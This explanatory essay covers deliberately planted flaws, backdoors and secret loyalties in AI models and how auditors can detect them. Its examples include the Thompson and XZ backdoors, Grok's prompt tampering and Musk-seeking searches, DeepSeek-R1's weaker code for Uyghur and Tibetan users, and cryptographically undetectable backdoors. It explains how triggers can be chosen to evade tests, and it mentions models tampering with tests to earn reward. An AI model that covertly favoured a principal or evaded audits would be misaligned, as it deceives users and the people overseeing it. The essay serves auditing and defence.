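# Deliberately inserted flaws in AI systems and how to check for hidden ones

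## What a deliberately flawed machine is

A deliberately flawed AI system is one that somebody has purposely given a property that makes it act contrary to what its users or overseers were told about it. The person responsible for the flaw may be an outside attacker, an employee of the developer, the developer itself, a researcher who needs a test case, or a designer who believes the flaw makes the system safer. Anyone who must decide whether to rely on an AI system has to consider such flaws, usually without knowing whether one exists. Security engineers have worked on this problem in ordinary software since the 1970s, and the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov built a story around it in 1947.

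### A robot among sixty-three

"Little Lost Robot", a story reprinted in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), is set at a research station where technicians sometimes work in weak gamma radiation. Every robot in Asimov's fiction obeys a First Law, which forbids it to harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Short exposure doesn't injure the technicians, but gamma rays destroy a robot's brain. The station's robots kept rushing in to drag people out, and either stopped the work or were destroyed on the way. Orders to stay back had no effect, because obedience ranks below the First Law. At the government's request, the manufacturer therefore built a few robots with only the first half of the law, which may not harm a person but don't have to prevent harm from another cause. To keep the change secret, the company left serial numbers off the whole model line and ordered the altered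 robots never to reveal their modification to unauthorised people.

Then a technician loses his temper and tells one of the altered robots, Nestor 10, to go lose himself. The robot obeys by hiding on a cargo ship that holds sixty-two unaltered robots of the same model. All sixty-three deny having worked at the station.

Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, spends five hours interviewing the robots. Her colleague Peter Bogert analyses the recordings for odd wording or response times and finds none. Next they drop a weight towards a seated man and deflect it at the last moment, repeating the test ten times. The First Law forces the sound robots to spring forward. Nestor 10 is free to sit still, but he springs forward with them. Calvin then places what the robots believe to be deadly electric cables in their path, expecting that only the sound robots will try to cross. None of them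 moves, because one robot had argued to the others overnight that a robot which dies on the way saves nobody. Calvin concludes that this was Nestor 10, who had talked the sound robots into behaving like him.

The test that works relies on the robots' knowledge of physics, not on the First Law. Calvin separates the robots and tells each one that gamma rays will lie between it and the person in danger, but she uses harmless infrared instead. A sound robot of this model can detect radiation but cannot tell one kind from another, so it stays put. Nestor 10 has learned physics at the station, so he recognises the infrared. He steps forward because he assumes that the others will recognise it too. Calvin had forbidden Bogert to quiz the robots on physics beforehand, because Nestor 10 could feign ignorance and would then be on his guard.

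The story raises three questions that apply to any deliberately flawed machine: why somebody put the flaw in, how a checker can find it, and whether anyone can trust the machine. In the story the reason is practical, and the secrecy around it causes much of the harm. The two experts disagree about trust. Bogert points out that the altered robots have worked for nine months without incident. Calvin replies that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it. She would sooner destroy all sixty-three robots, at thirty thousand dollars each, than let the wrong one leave. Afterward she has the remaining altered robots scrapped, although they have done nothing wrong.

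Calvin is also in a far better position than most real checkers. She knows what the flaw is and that exactly one of the sixty-three machines has it, which leaves sixty-two sound copies for comparison.

### The same problem in ordinary software

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the binary form that a computer runs. A compiler is itself a program, usually translated by an older version of itself. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how this can be used to hide a backdoor. He altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the program that checks passwords at login, it added a second password known only to him. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added another that inserted both changes whenever the compiler translated a compiler.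 After one round of translation, he could delete both changes from the source, and every compiler built from it would still carry the backdoor.

Thompson's moral was that people cannot trust code they did not write entirely themselves, however closely they inspect the source. Cox (2023), in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, obtained the original program from Thompson and ran it. It consisted of 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. In the 1970s, Thompson had arranged for another group of programmers to copy the altered compiler and watched whether they would find the backdoor. A mistake in his code made the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself, and the programmers noticed that something was wrong. By his account, they broke the mechanism without ever learning what it was.

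Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* proposes a defence that rebuilds the suspect compiler by an independent route. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with a different, trusted compiler, then uses the result to compile the source again. If the output matches the suspect binary bit for bit, the source accurately describes the binary. Wheeler proved this formally in 2009 and tested the method on four compilers, one of which he had corrupted himself. A compiler that passes may still be malicious, but a reader can discover that from its source.

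Thompson's backdoor was a demonstration, but in 2024 someone planted a real one in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that two releases contained hidden code that interfered with SSH, the program people use to log in to remote machines. Part of that code was present only in the packaged release files, so a reviewer who read only the public source repository could not have seen all of it. The code also stayed inactive under some conditions that an investigator would create, such as running certain debugging tools, which Freund took to be a measure against analysis. The contributor who inserted the backdoor, under the name Jia Tan, had spent more than two years gaining the standing to do so. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, the project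 had for years depended on a single maintainer working in his own time.

Freund found the backdoor by accident. In a comment under LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he recounts that he was running small speed measurements and wanted little else running on the machine when he saw that failed logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. A login attempt that used to take about 0.3 seconds now took about 0.8. He then remembered an odd error message from some weeks before. The Star's *Why a near-miss cyberattack put US officials and the tech industry on edge* (2024) quotes him as saying that the find "really required a lot of coincidences". By the time he found it, the code had reached several test versions of Linux, though apparently nobody had used it yet.

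With Nestor 10's physics, the growing compiler and the slow login, the checkers noticed a side effect, and nobody caught the flaw doing what its maker had built it to do. Flaws without side effects tend to go unnoticed, so the known cases probably over-represent clumsy work and are weak evidence that deliberate flaws can generally be found this way.

### Why nobody can read a language model as code

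A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It does this through a long series of multiplications and additions with fixed numbers called weights. Large models have many billions of weights. The code for this arithmetic is short and fairly standard, and the same code may behave entirely differently with different weights.

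Developers set the weights by training the model, not by choosing them by hand. The weights start at random values, and the model's output is noise. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. After each batch, an algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would have made the actual next tokens more probable, and applies it. If w stands for all the weights, pretraining searches for values of w that make the average of −log p(next token | preceding text; w) as small as possible. That expression contains no term for honesty or for whose interests the model will serve. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, or on scores that people or other programs give to its answers. This stage turns a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests.

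Someone can insert a flaw at each stage. A person who controls even part of the training examples can add poisoned data, which are examples meant to teach the model a behaviour its trainers did not choose. A person who has the weights can fine-tune them again or edit them directly.

In source code, Thompson's backdoor was a rule to insert one piece of text when another appeared, and a programmer who saw those lines would have understood them. A model that has learned the same rule contains no such lines. A single behaviour typically depends on a great many weights, and each weight plays a part in many behaviours, so a value of 0.0137 at some position means nothing on its own. No programmer chose that value, so there is nobody to ask what it was for. Researchers can study the weights and the activity they produce, and sometimes trace a behaviour to part of the network, but they have to work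 by experiment because nobody designed the network in detail.

Wheeler's remedy is also hard to apply to AI models. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training code. If a checker repeated the training and got exactly the same weights, he would know that the weights came from that data. But the data would still be too large for anyone to read, and he could not work out from it in advance what the model will do.

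### The checker's vocabulary

One invented example can illustrate all the terms. A company uses a language model to translate contracts. Somebody trained the model so that, whenever a contract names a particular shipping firm, it softens the clauses that make that firm liable for damage. The translations are otherwise accurate.

The softening is a backdoor, a deliberate flaw that stays inactive until a particular input or situation, called the trigger, appears. Here the trigger is the firm's name. A trigger can also be a date, a language, or signs that the model is being used in a real company rather than tested. Some deliberate flaws have no trigger. A model that softened every liability clause, for example, would have a deliberate flaw but no backdoor.

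A checker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. She can submit contracts and compare the translations with a human translator's, but she will see nothing unusual unless one of her contracts names the firm. With white-box access, she can also read the model's weights and its internal activity, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. She might then notice that one company name produces a pattern that other company names do not, though she would still have to recognise what the pattern means.

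An audit is a systematic search for hidden behaviour in a model. For example, three people with a stated level of access could have a week to find out whether the translator treats any party to a contract differently from the rest. To test such a team, researchers can make a planted-flaw model, which is a model they have given a known flaw so that others can test audits on it. They might train a fresh copy of the translator to favour a fictitious firm, give it to the team without comment, and see whether the team names the firm. Research papers usually call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with the laboratory mouse.

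### Deliberate flaws, bugs and accidental goals

Machines also do unwanted things for other reasons. A bug is a mistake that makes a program do something its maker didn't intend. Thompson made this distinction when he said his alteration would have counted as a bug if he hadn't made it on purpose. Training can also produce a bad goal by accident. If developers reward a programming model each time its code passes a set of tests, it may learn to tamper with the tests, since that earns the reward too. The developers didn't want this outcome and made no mistake in the model's own code, but the reward didn't match what they intended.

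The three differ in their history, which behaviour alone may not reveal. In 2003 somebody tried to slip two lines of code into the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The lines appeared to check whether a user had administrator rights, but they granted those rights because they contained one equals sign where a comparison needs two. This looked like a typing error. The categories can also mix within one machine. In Asimov's story, the manufacturer weakened the First Law on purpose, but nobody planned for a robot to hide from its makers. It hid because of the combination of the weakened law, the secrecy and one angry order.

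For a checker, the main difference between a bug and a deliberate flaw is that someone can adapt the deliberate flaw to evade her tests. A bug appears whenever its conditions occur, and with enough use somebody will run into it. The maker of a deliberate flaw can learn which tests are commonly used, choose a trigger that none of them contains, and try the flawed system on those tests before releasing it. The maker can also fix problems that attract attention. When the first XZ release caused crashes and error messages, the next one contained changes intended to stop them. An accidental bad goal falls between the two. Nobody has fitted it to the tests, but a capable enough model could come to behave well only when it appears to be under observation, and the checker would then face much the same difficulty as with a planted flaw.

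In other ways, deliberate flaws are easier to look for. Somebody had to insert them, which may have left a trail in accounts, files and logs. A backdoor is also useful to its maker only if they can cause or predict the trigger and gain something from the resulting behaviour. A checker can therefore ask who would benefit from a corrupted system and what it would have to do for them, which leaves far fewer possibilities than everything that might go wrong. This helps especially with secret loyalties, where a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person, company or state. It helps less when the checker would not think of the purpose. At Asimov's station, for example, the management ordered the altered robots to get its work done, so a checker who considered only the station's enemies would have missed the people responsible.

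A backdoor in a language model also lacks the kind of clue that exposed both software cases, a change in file size or running time. Cox's clean compiler takes up 10,724 bytes and the altered one 12,918, and the XZ backdoor added half a second to each login. Developers normally fix the number of weights in a model before training, so training a backdoor into those weights doesn't enlarge the file or change the amount of arithmetic the model performs for each token. Any side effects of the backdoor will appear in the model's answers or its internal activity.

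## Stating what has to be ruled out, and whose intention counts

A checker can treat an odd answer from a model as a sign of a flaw only if they know what the answer should have been. Wheeler could compare a compiler with its source code, but nobody has an exact description of what a language model should do with every input. If a customer asks for a model with "no hidden defects", the checker can't test for that until the two agree on a standard for the model's behavior.

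### Three standards that can disagree

The checker could judge the model against the developer's published description of how it should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec for ChatGPT. She could instead judge it against what the developer privately wants from it, or against the interests of the people who use it or are affected by it.

The invented contract translator mentioned earlier softens liability clauses whenever a contract names a certain shipping firm. If a bribed employee inserted that behaviour, the model fails by every standard. It doesn't provide the accurate translations that the product page promises and the developer wanted, and customers sign contracts that don't protect them.

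Now suppose the developer's owner holds shares in the shipping firm and ordered the change himself. The model does what the developer wants, so a checker who went by the developer's intention would have to pass it, although the customers are no better off. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting advanced models from tampering, avoids this result by defining integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". The owner had the authority to order the change, but his order was secret. The report also singles out executives as insiders who need particular scrutiny, since senior people can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review.

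In another version, the shipping firm sells the translator under its own name and states on the opening screen that the translations favour the carrier. The softening is the same, but users can now reject the product or have someone else check the translation. Loyalty to one side is not in itself a defect. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to protect the party they act for, says that loyalty depends on role, because the model has to judge whose interests it represents and who may see which information. An agent that keeps its client's highest acceptable price from the seller is doing its job. The owner's translator has a hidden defect, even though he wanted the bias, because he concealed it from people who relied on the translator's accuracy.

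Disclosure protects only the people who see it. The other party to the contract may receive a finished translation and never see the disclosure on the opening screen. A checker who accepts disclosure as a defence should therefore write down who must have received it.

A published description may also be missing or too vague to breach. Fast Company Middle East reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduced its chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing a system card, the technical document that companies usually issue with a new model. It is hard to use the interests of users and the public as the standard instead, because people disagree about them, especially in politics. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to test models for political bias and to require neutrality in the ones it buys, but they concede that any assessment of neutrality involves subjective judgement and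 can easily become politicised.

Voting advice is one example. In early 2026, Musk promoted Grok 4.20 as the least "politically correct" chatbot, and Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* quotes an xAI spokesperson as saying the company built it to pursue "maximum truth". That October, Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reported on a study of nearly 500 elections by Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University. Grok recommended the Republican candidate in 92% of them, while OpenAI's GPT leaned the other way. Customers could regard Grok's lean as disclosed if they chose it for its advertised politics, but not if they took "maximum truth" literally.

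OpenAI had told Fox News that the Model Spec requires an objective point of view and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed detectable political bias. A consistent lean in voting advice would conflict with that requirement whether or not anybody at OpenAI wanted it. The study doesn't establish where either lean came from. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so the sources it finds probably influence its choices heavily. But the researchers also found that some requests to Grok contained additional instructions that were not visible.

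### Kinds of deliberate flaw

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on models into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse at its work, for instance less intelligent or more expensive to run. Ordinary performance tests catch this fairly easily. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker, and they describe three forms of it.

The mildest form is systematic ideological bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party on every subject. This could do a lot of harm if a whole civil service relied on the model. But the slant is always present, so an evaluator can find it by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly. Removing it is harder, because developers train these models on trillions of tokens and can rarely trace a slant to particular examples.

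A basic backdoor is harder to find because it can stay inactive throughout an evaluation. One of the report's examples is a military drone that works normally until it detects a particular visual marker on the battlefield, and then fails to attack. Another is a coding model that recognises from context that it is working on US government software and introduces subtle security holes.

The most serious form in the long run is a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which the model schemes for an attacker in many different situations without needing a fixed trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models they knew lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation for this, but might soon acquire them. They add that an attacker could use the same method, such as poisoned data, to create either a basic backdoor or a secret loyalty, depending mainly on how capable the model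 is. By this reasoning, a technique that produces only a crude bias in one model might produce strategic behaviour in a stronger successor.

This classification is based on the attacker's goal, but a checker usually sees only the effects. A model that writes bad code for one country's agencies and good code for everyone else could be an example of sabotage or a backdoor. The checker can test for the flaw without deciding which it is, as long as she has described when the bad code appears and what is wrong with it.

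### Secret loyalties and their two dimensions

Much of the concern about secret loyalties comes from work on seizures of power. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists secret loyalties as one of three risk factors, along with AI workforces that obey only an institution's leaders and exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. It distinguishes secret loyalties from overt ones, such as directives in a published specification, which market pressure, governance and public scrutiny may be able to correct.

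The definition in the paper's abstract doesn't mention intention. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same paper, counts a model as having a secret loyalty only if somebody has "intentionally caused" it to serve the principal. A loyalty that arose by accident could therefore meet the abstract's definition but not the summary's.

The research agenda arranges secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty takes effect, from a single trigger that the attacker chose to a continuous assessment by the model of whether the moment is right. Action breadth is the range of things the model may then do, from one prescribed act to whatever it judges most useful to the principal. Invented examples can fill the corners:

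| Example | Activation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A translator softens liability clauses when a contract names one shipping firm | Narrow | Narrow |
| An office assistant serves a minister in any way it can after he enters a password | Narrow | Wide |
| A financial adviser looks for an opening in every conversation to recommend one bank | Wide | Narrow |
| A general assistant helps a foreign state whenever it judges this useful and safe | Wide | Wide |

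Real flaws may fall between the corners. Banerjee and Aarne describe an imaginary coding agent that inserts several kinds of bugs when it sees signs that software is American, such as the style of its comments. Its trigger is broader than a password, and it has some discretion over which bug to insert, but it does nothing except write insecure code. The drone belongs in the narrow corner because both its trigger and its behaviour are narrow.

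Where a flaw falls on these dimensions affects how a checker can look for it. Kwon explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that in an ordinary backdoor, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the response during training. In a broad loyalty, the attacker supplies only a goal, such as advancing X's interests, and the model works out the rest. It must have some representation of who X is and what X wants, recognise an opportunity, and weigh the risk of discovery. Because a broad loyalty has no fixed link between one particular input and one particular output, methods that search for such a link may find nothing.

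Kwon points out that the checker has a compensating advantage, because the plausible principals form a finite list, whereas a trigger can be almost any string or image. She can at least begin to investigate, for example, whether a model is loyal to its developer. Each investigation takes more work, however, because she can verify a suspected trigger by running the input and looking at the output, but to verify a loyalty she needs many different situations and a way to tell favouritism from chance.

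She also has to decide what favouritism would look like. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes several forms. A model may promote its principal's interests at other people's expense. It may work better, or ignore its usual restrictions, when it believes a task comes from the principal. Or it may flatter him and trust his statements too readily. A test that compares how the model describes various politicians could detect the flattery but miss the special treatment of his tasks.

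A loyal model that takes instructions from its principal must recognise him, perhaps by a password, something only he would know or his way of writing. The same essay points out that a checker can therefore impersonate the principal and see what the model does. Kwon describes a different weakness in the most ambitious schemes. A model meant to help someone seize power years later will probably have been replaced by then, so it has to pass its loyalty on to its successors. To do that, it must interfere with training data, weights or development decisions, which its developer can guard. This protection fails if it relies on other models that already share the loyalty.

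Most of this is reasoning about models that nobody has built yet. The existing experiments concern narrow loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors did better once they knew the principal, though detection remained low overall.

### Grok and DeepSeek-R1

Several public chatbots have behaved as if they served somebody's interests. On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about other things. According to an xAI statement reproduced in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The new prompt directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a chatbot's operator places before each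 conversation, so a person can alter it without touching the model's weights.

Training does not write new sentences into a prompt, so on xAI's account somebody acted on purpose. The evidence doesn't show who it was, or whether that person expected the subject to appear in unrelated conversations, which gave the change away within hours. xAI said the change had bypassed its code review (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025), but did not say what had happened to the staff involved (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). It had given the same explanation for an incident that February (The Decoder, 2025). The claim that the change was unauthorised comes from xAI, which had an interest in making it.

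xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, IT-Online reported, so that the public could review each change. This gave outside checkers a text to compare with the chatbot's behaviour. It reassures them only if the service sends the model no other instructions, which is why the additional instructions in the 2026 election study deserve an explanation.

The evidence of intent was much weaker in a case two months later. Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own (The Star, *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views*, 2025). The programmer Willison got the same result on his first attempt (*Grok*, 2025). He asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok's displayed reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject,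 with the comment that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok then answered "Israel". In another user's run, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

Willison obtained Grok's system prompt by asking for it. The prompt did not mention Musk and instructed Grok to look for sources representing all parties on controversial questions. When he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran several searches and produced a long comparison of both sides. He guessed that Grok was drawing on the facts that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI, and so looked for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion. On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation. It added a line to the prompt requiring Grok to rely on independent analysis, not the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

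The dependence on the word "you" fits this explanation, and so does Grok's searching in plain view. Someone who wanted a secret loyalty would more likely have trained the model to hide it. But the clean prompt rules out only one way of producing the behaviour. If xAI had rewarded agreement with Musk during training, users might have seen the same searches. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ* suggests a possibility in between, that agreeing with the owner happened to go along with high scores in training and the model learned to do it without anyone planning this. The public evidence can't distinguish between these explanations, but training records might. The correction also doesn't show whether the model still has the tendency, because a new line in the prompt does not change the weights.

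*DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses Grok alongside a finding about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The American security company CrowdStrike published the finding on 20 November 2025 in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. Its researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and paired each with 121 different phrases, one at a time, that said whom the code was for but had no bearing on the task. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model rated the security of the code. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a person's ratings of 85 of the answers.

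With no added phrase in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the two percentages give 43%. There were 250 answers per phrase, so the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable answers, about 20 more than expected at the baseline rate. In a search through 121 phrases, one gap of that size could be partly luck. Luck is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up, the model repeatedly built a website for a Uyghur community with no working login protection, leaving even the administrator's page open to everyone, while a football fan club's site had milder faults.

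DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Its reasoning text sometimes contained a full plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the model directly, with no filter, so this behavior must come from the weights.

Deliberate training is a plausible explanation for the refusals. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, although VentureBeat wrote that the company was "weaponizing" Chinese regulation. CrowdStrike proposed instead that political training had taught the model to associate these groups with something bad, and that this had spread to the quality of its work. Researchers call this kind of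 spread emergent misalignment.

The details count against a deliberate backdoor, although one is conceivable, since a state that spies on Uyghur organisations would benefit from holes in their websites. Almost three quarters of the answers in the Tibet case contained no serious hole, and one faulty program for a Tibetan financial institution wasn't valid code, so it would be no use to an intruder. A side effect of training explains the erratic quality at least as well. CrowdStrike's phrases also included "run by the Islamic State". If the code for that group were equally poor, that would suggest a general association with disapproved groups and weaken the case for a specifically Chinese interest.

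### Whether intention matters to a checker

A Tibetan bank with an insecure website is in the same danger whether or not DeepSeek intended the flaw. The test is also the same in either case, since a checker changes the name in the request and compares the results. If checkers had to prove intent before reporting a defect, they would have to pass both DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 on the public evidence, and any developer who had planted a flaw could call it an accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ* argues that if accidental loyalties turn out to be common, they will provide cover for intentional ones. It concludes that developers need to both prevent tampering and audit the trained model for loyalties nobody inserted.

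An attacker's intention can even mislead someone looking for the flaw. An attacker who wants a model to serve him faces much the same problem as a developer who wants it to be honest, and training may give either of them a model they didn't intend. The essay describes an attacker who hands power to models he believes are loyal, then discovers that they have a different goal. A checker who looked only for the goal the attacker intended would miss the one the models actually have.

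Intention gives the checker some help in deciding whom to test for, which is the usual argument for considering it. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers, followed by insiders and terrorist organisations, and expect little from ordinary criminals because stealing data or weights pays better. This ranking helps the checker divide her time. But she has a short list of possible principals because a loyalty has to be *to* somebody, even when it is accidental. Musk would belong on the list for Grok even if nobody at xAI had ever thought of making it loyal to him.

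Suspected intent more clearly affects where an auditor looks and how far she trusts a clean result, because only a planted flaw can leave evidence of tampering or be designed to evade her tests. Intent also matters for deterrence, since the threat of losing a career can influence a person but not a training process.

After a loyalty is discovered, whoever decides on sanctions has to judge whether it was intended. According to the essay, a model's fondness for a famous employee would justify examining the model further but not the employee, because language models pick up strange habits and are likely to fix on a name that occurs often in the training data. A loyalty that seemed designed to escape notice would be much more incriminating. The essay also considers accidental loyalties less dangerous, since most principals would presumably report one they discovered, though it estimates that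 "probably at least two" heads of AI companies would side with the model instead.

It is better for the checker to consider intent only when planning the check. If an undisclosed behaviour departs from the agreed standard, the model fails, whatever the cause. Guesses about who might have wanted such a behaviour help the checker choose tests and decide which records to request.

### A claim specific enough to test

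For the contract translator, a customer and a checker might agree on the following statement:

> Nobody who could change the model's training data, weights or prompt before its release caused it to favour any of the twenty shipping firms on our list. When a contract names one of these firms, the model weakens a clause on liability for damage at most 0.1 percentage points more often than when the same contract names an invented firm.

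Anyone with access could have inserted the flaw, including the developer's executives, its data suppliers and intruders. The possible principals are the twenty firms. The activation is a firm's name in a contract, and the action is to weaken a particular kind of clause. The comparison with an invented firm is necessary because every translator makes mistakes, so an occasional weak clause does not show favouritism. Two lawyers who read both languages could judge the clauses without knowing which firm the contract named.

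The tolerated rate depends on how many extra weak clauses the customer can accept. If he sends 5,000 such contracts a year, each with one liability clause, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points allows about five more weak clauses a year. He may find that too many and pay for a stricter test. He can't sensibly demand zero, because a checker could never finish confirming it.

The statement doesn't cover a firm outside the list, a trigger such as the name of a port, or a change to the payment terms. The customer has to decide which of these are worth a separate claim. A claim of "no hidden defects" would have seemed to cover all three, but it wouldn't have committed anyone to running a test.

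Its two sentences also require different evidence. Records of access and training are evidence of who changed the model, while translated contracts are evidence of what it does. If the contracts show too many weakened clauses, the translator fails even if the records show nothing wrong. If the translations look fine but the records show that someone secretly altered the weights, the checker should not rely on the translations, because that person may have known which contracts she would use.

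## What no test of a finished model can prove

The claim about the contract translator covers twenty named firms, so a checker can put each name into enough contracts and count the weakened clauses. Customers often want a broader assurance that the model will not misbehave on any input. Nobody can try every input, so that assurance has to come from a sample of inputs and an argument about the rest. The argument works for accidental faults but fails when somebody has chosen the input on which the model misbehaves.

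### A million clean tests

Suppose the checker draws n requests at random from those that users send, tests the model on each independently, and sees no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, she can reject every value of p that makes this probability smaller than 0.05. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a cutoff of p ≈ 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

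A million tests without a failure put the failure rate below about three in a million. That is a good result for a small service, but a model that handles a billion requests a day could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure, and somebody would have to judge every answer. If the judge overlooks half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/n, where n is the number of tests. The calculation also covers only requests like those tested, so tests on a million English contracts put no limit on the failure rate for Portuguese ones.

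Suppose someone has built the model to misbehave only when a request contains a secret key of 64 random bits, about as much information as eleven random letters and digits. There are 2^64 such keys, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A checker who tries a million keys a second would take about 290,000 years on average to find the right one. If she ran a million tests, they would almost certainly all come back clean whether or not the key existed.

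The 3/n bound is still correct here. If every request contained one random 64-bit string, a service with a billion requests a day would hit the key by accident about once in 50 million years. But the owner of the key can send it whenever he wants the behaviour, and the model then misbehaves every time. The danger depends on how often he uses the flaw and for what, but the failure rate measures only how often ordinary users run into it.

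A checker could do much better than guessing if a close guess produced some detectable sign, as some combination locks click when one wheel is right. The next question is whether an attacker can build a model that shows no such sign under any test, including tests nobody has invented yet.

### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to answer whether testing a finished model can rule out a hidden flaw. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company wants to sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by making a tiny change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on customers whose outcomes it knows, but this will not show how the model behaves on inputs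 that almost never occur.

Their definition involves three procedures:

- **Train** is the honest training procedure. It takes examples from the data and returns a classifier h, a function that gives each input x the answer +1 or −1, here "approve" or "refuse".
- **Backdoor** is the dishonest alternative. It returns a classifier h′ together with a secret backdoor key.
- **Activate** takes any input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′ that lies within a fixed small distance of x and gets the opposite answer: h′(x′) = −h′(x).

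The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the output of Backdoor from the output of Train. A test, in this sense, is any program A that examines a model and answers 1 or 0. It is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter λ, a number such as the length of the key. The definition requires that for every efficient A,

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h′) = 1]| ≤ λ^(−ω(1)),

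which means that as λ grows, the gap between the two probabilities shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ², or any other fixed power. Black-box undetectability requires this only of tests with black-box access, while white-box undetectability requires it even of tests that read every weight.

Earlier researchers called a backdoor undetectable if it got past the detectors available at the time, and a better detector often followed. This definition instead covers all efficient tests. It also compares the model with those produced by a particular honest procedure, Train, so the checker must decide whether Train could have produced the model she has. An undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably reduce accuracy, because measuring accuracy is itself an efficient test.

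### Why questioning the model fails

The black-box result relies on digital signatures. A person with a secret key can sign a message by attaching a string that anyone can verify with the matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider a model that gives the same answers as the original except on inputs that contain a valid signature from the backdoor's owner. Suppose an efficient test could tell the two models apart by querying them. It would have to submit an input on which their answers differ, and every such input contains a valid signature. The test would therefore have forged a signature, and anybody could use the test to break the signature scheme. If the scheme is secure, no such test exists.

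The result assumes only that there are one-way functions, which a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot quickly reverse. Mathematicians have not proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. The result holds for every training procedure, even if the checker has a clean copy of the model. In Asimov's story, Calvin had sixty-two sound robots for comparison and needed only a situation in which Nestor 10 would act differently. Here the checker can query both models but has no efficient way to find an input on which they differ.

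Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that the backdoor is non-replicable, meaning that watching the owner use it many times does not help anyone make a new trigger. An investigator who finds a triggering input in a log can replay it to demonstrate the misbehaviour, but cannot use it to work out other triggers.

The theorem covers only the model's answers, so it doesn't rule out detection through other clues, such as the processor time that led Freund to the XZ backdoor. A checker with white-box access still can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, but she may be able to see that the model contains machinery for checking signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide in this construction. She could then reject the model without ever having seen it misbehave.

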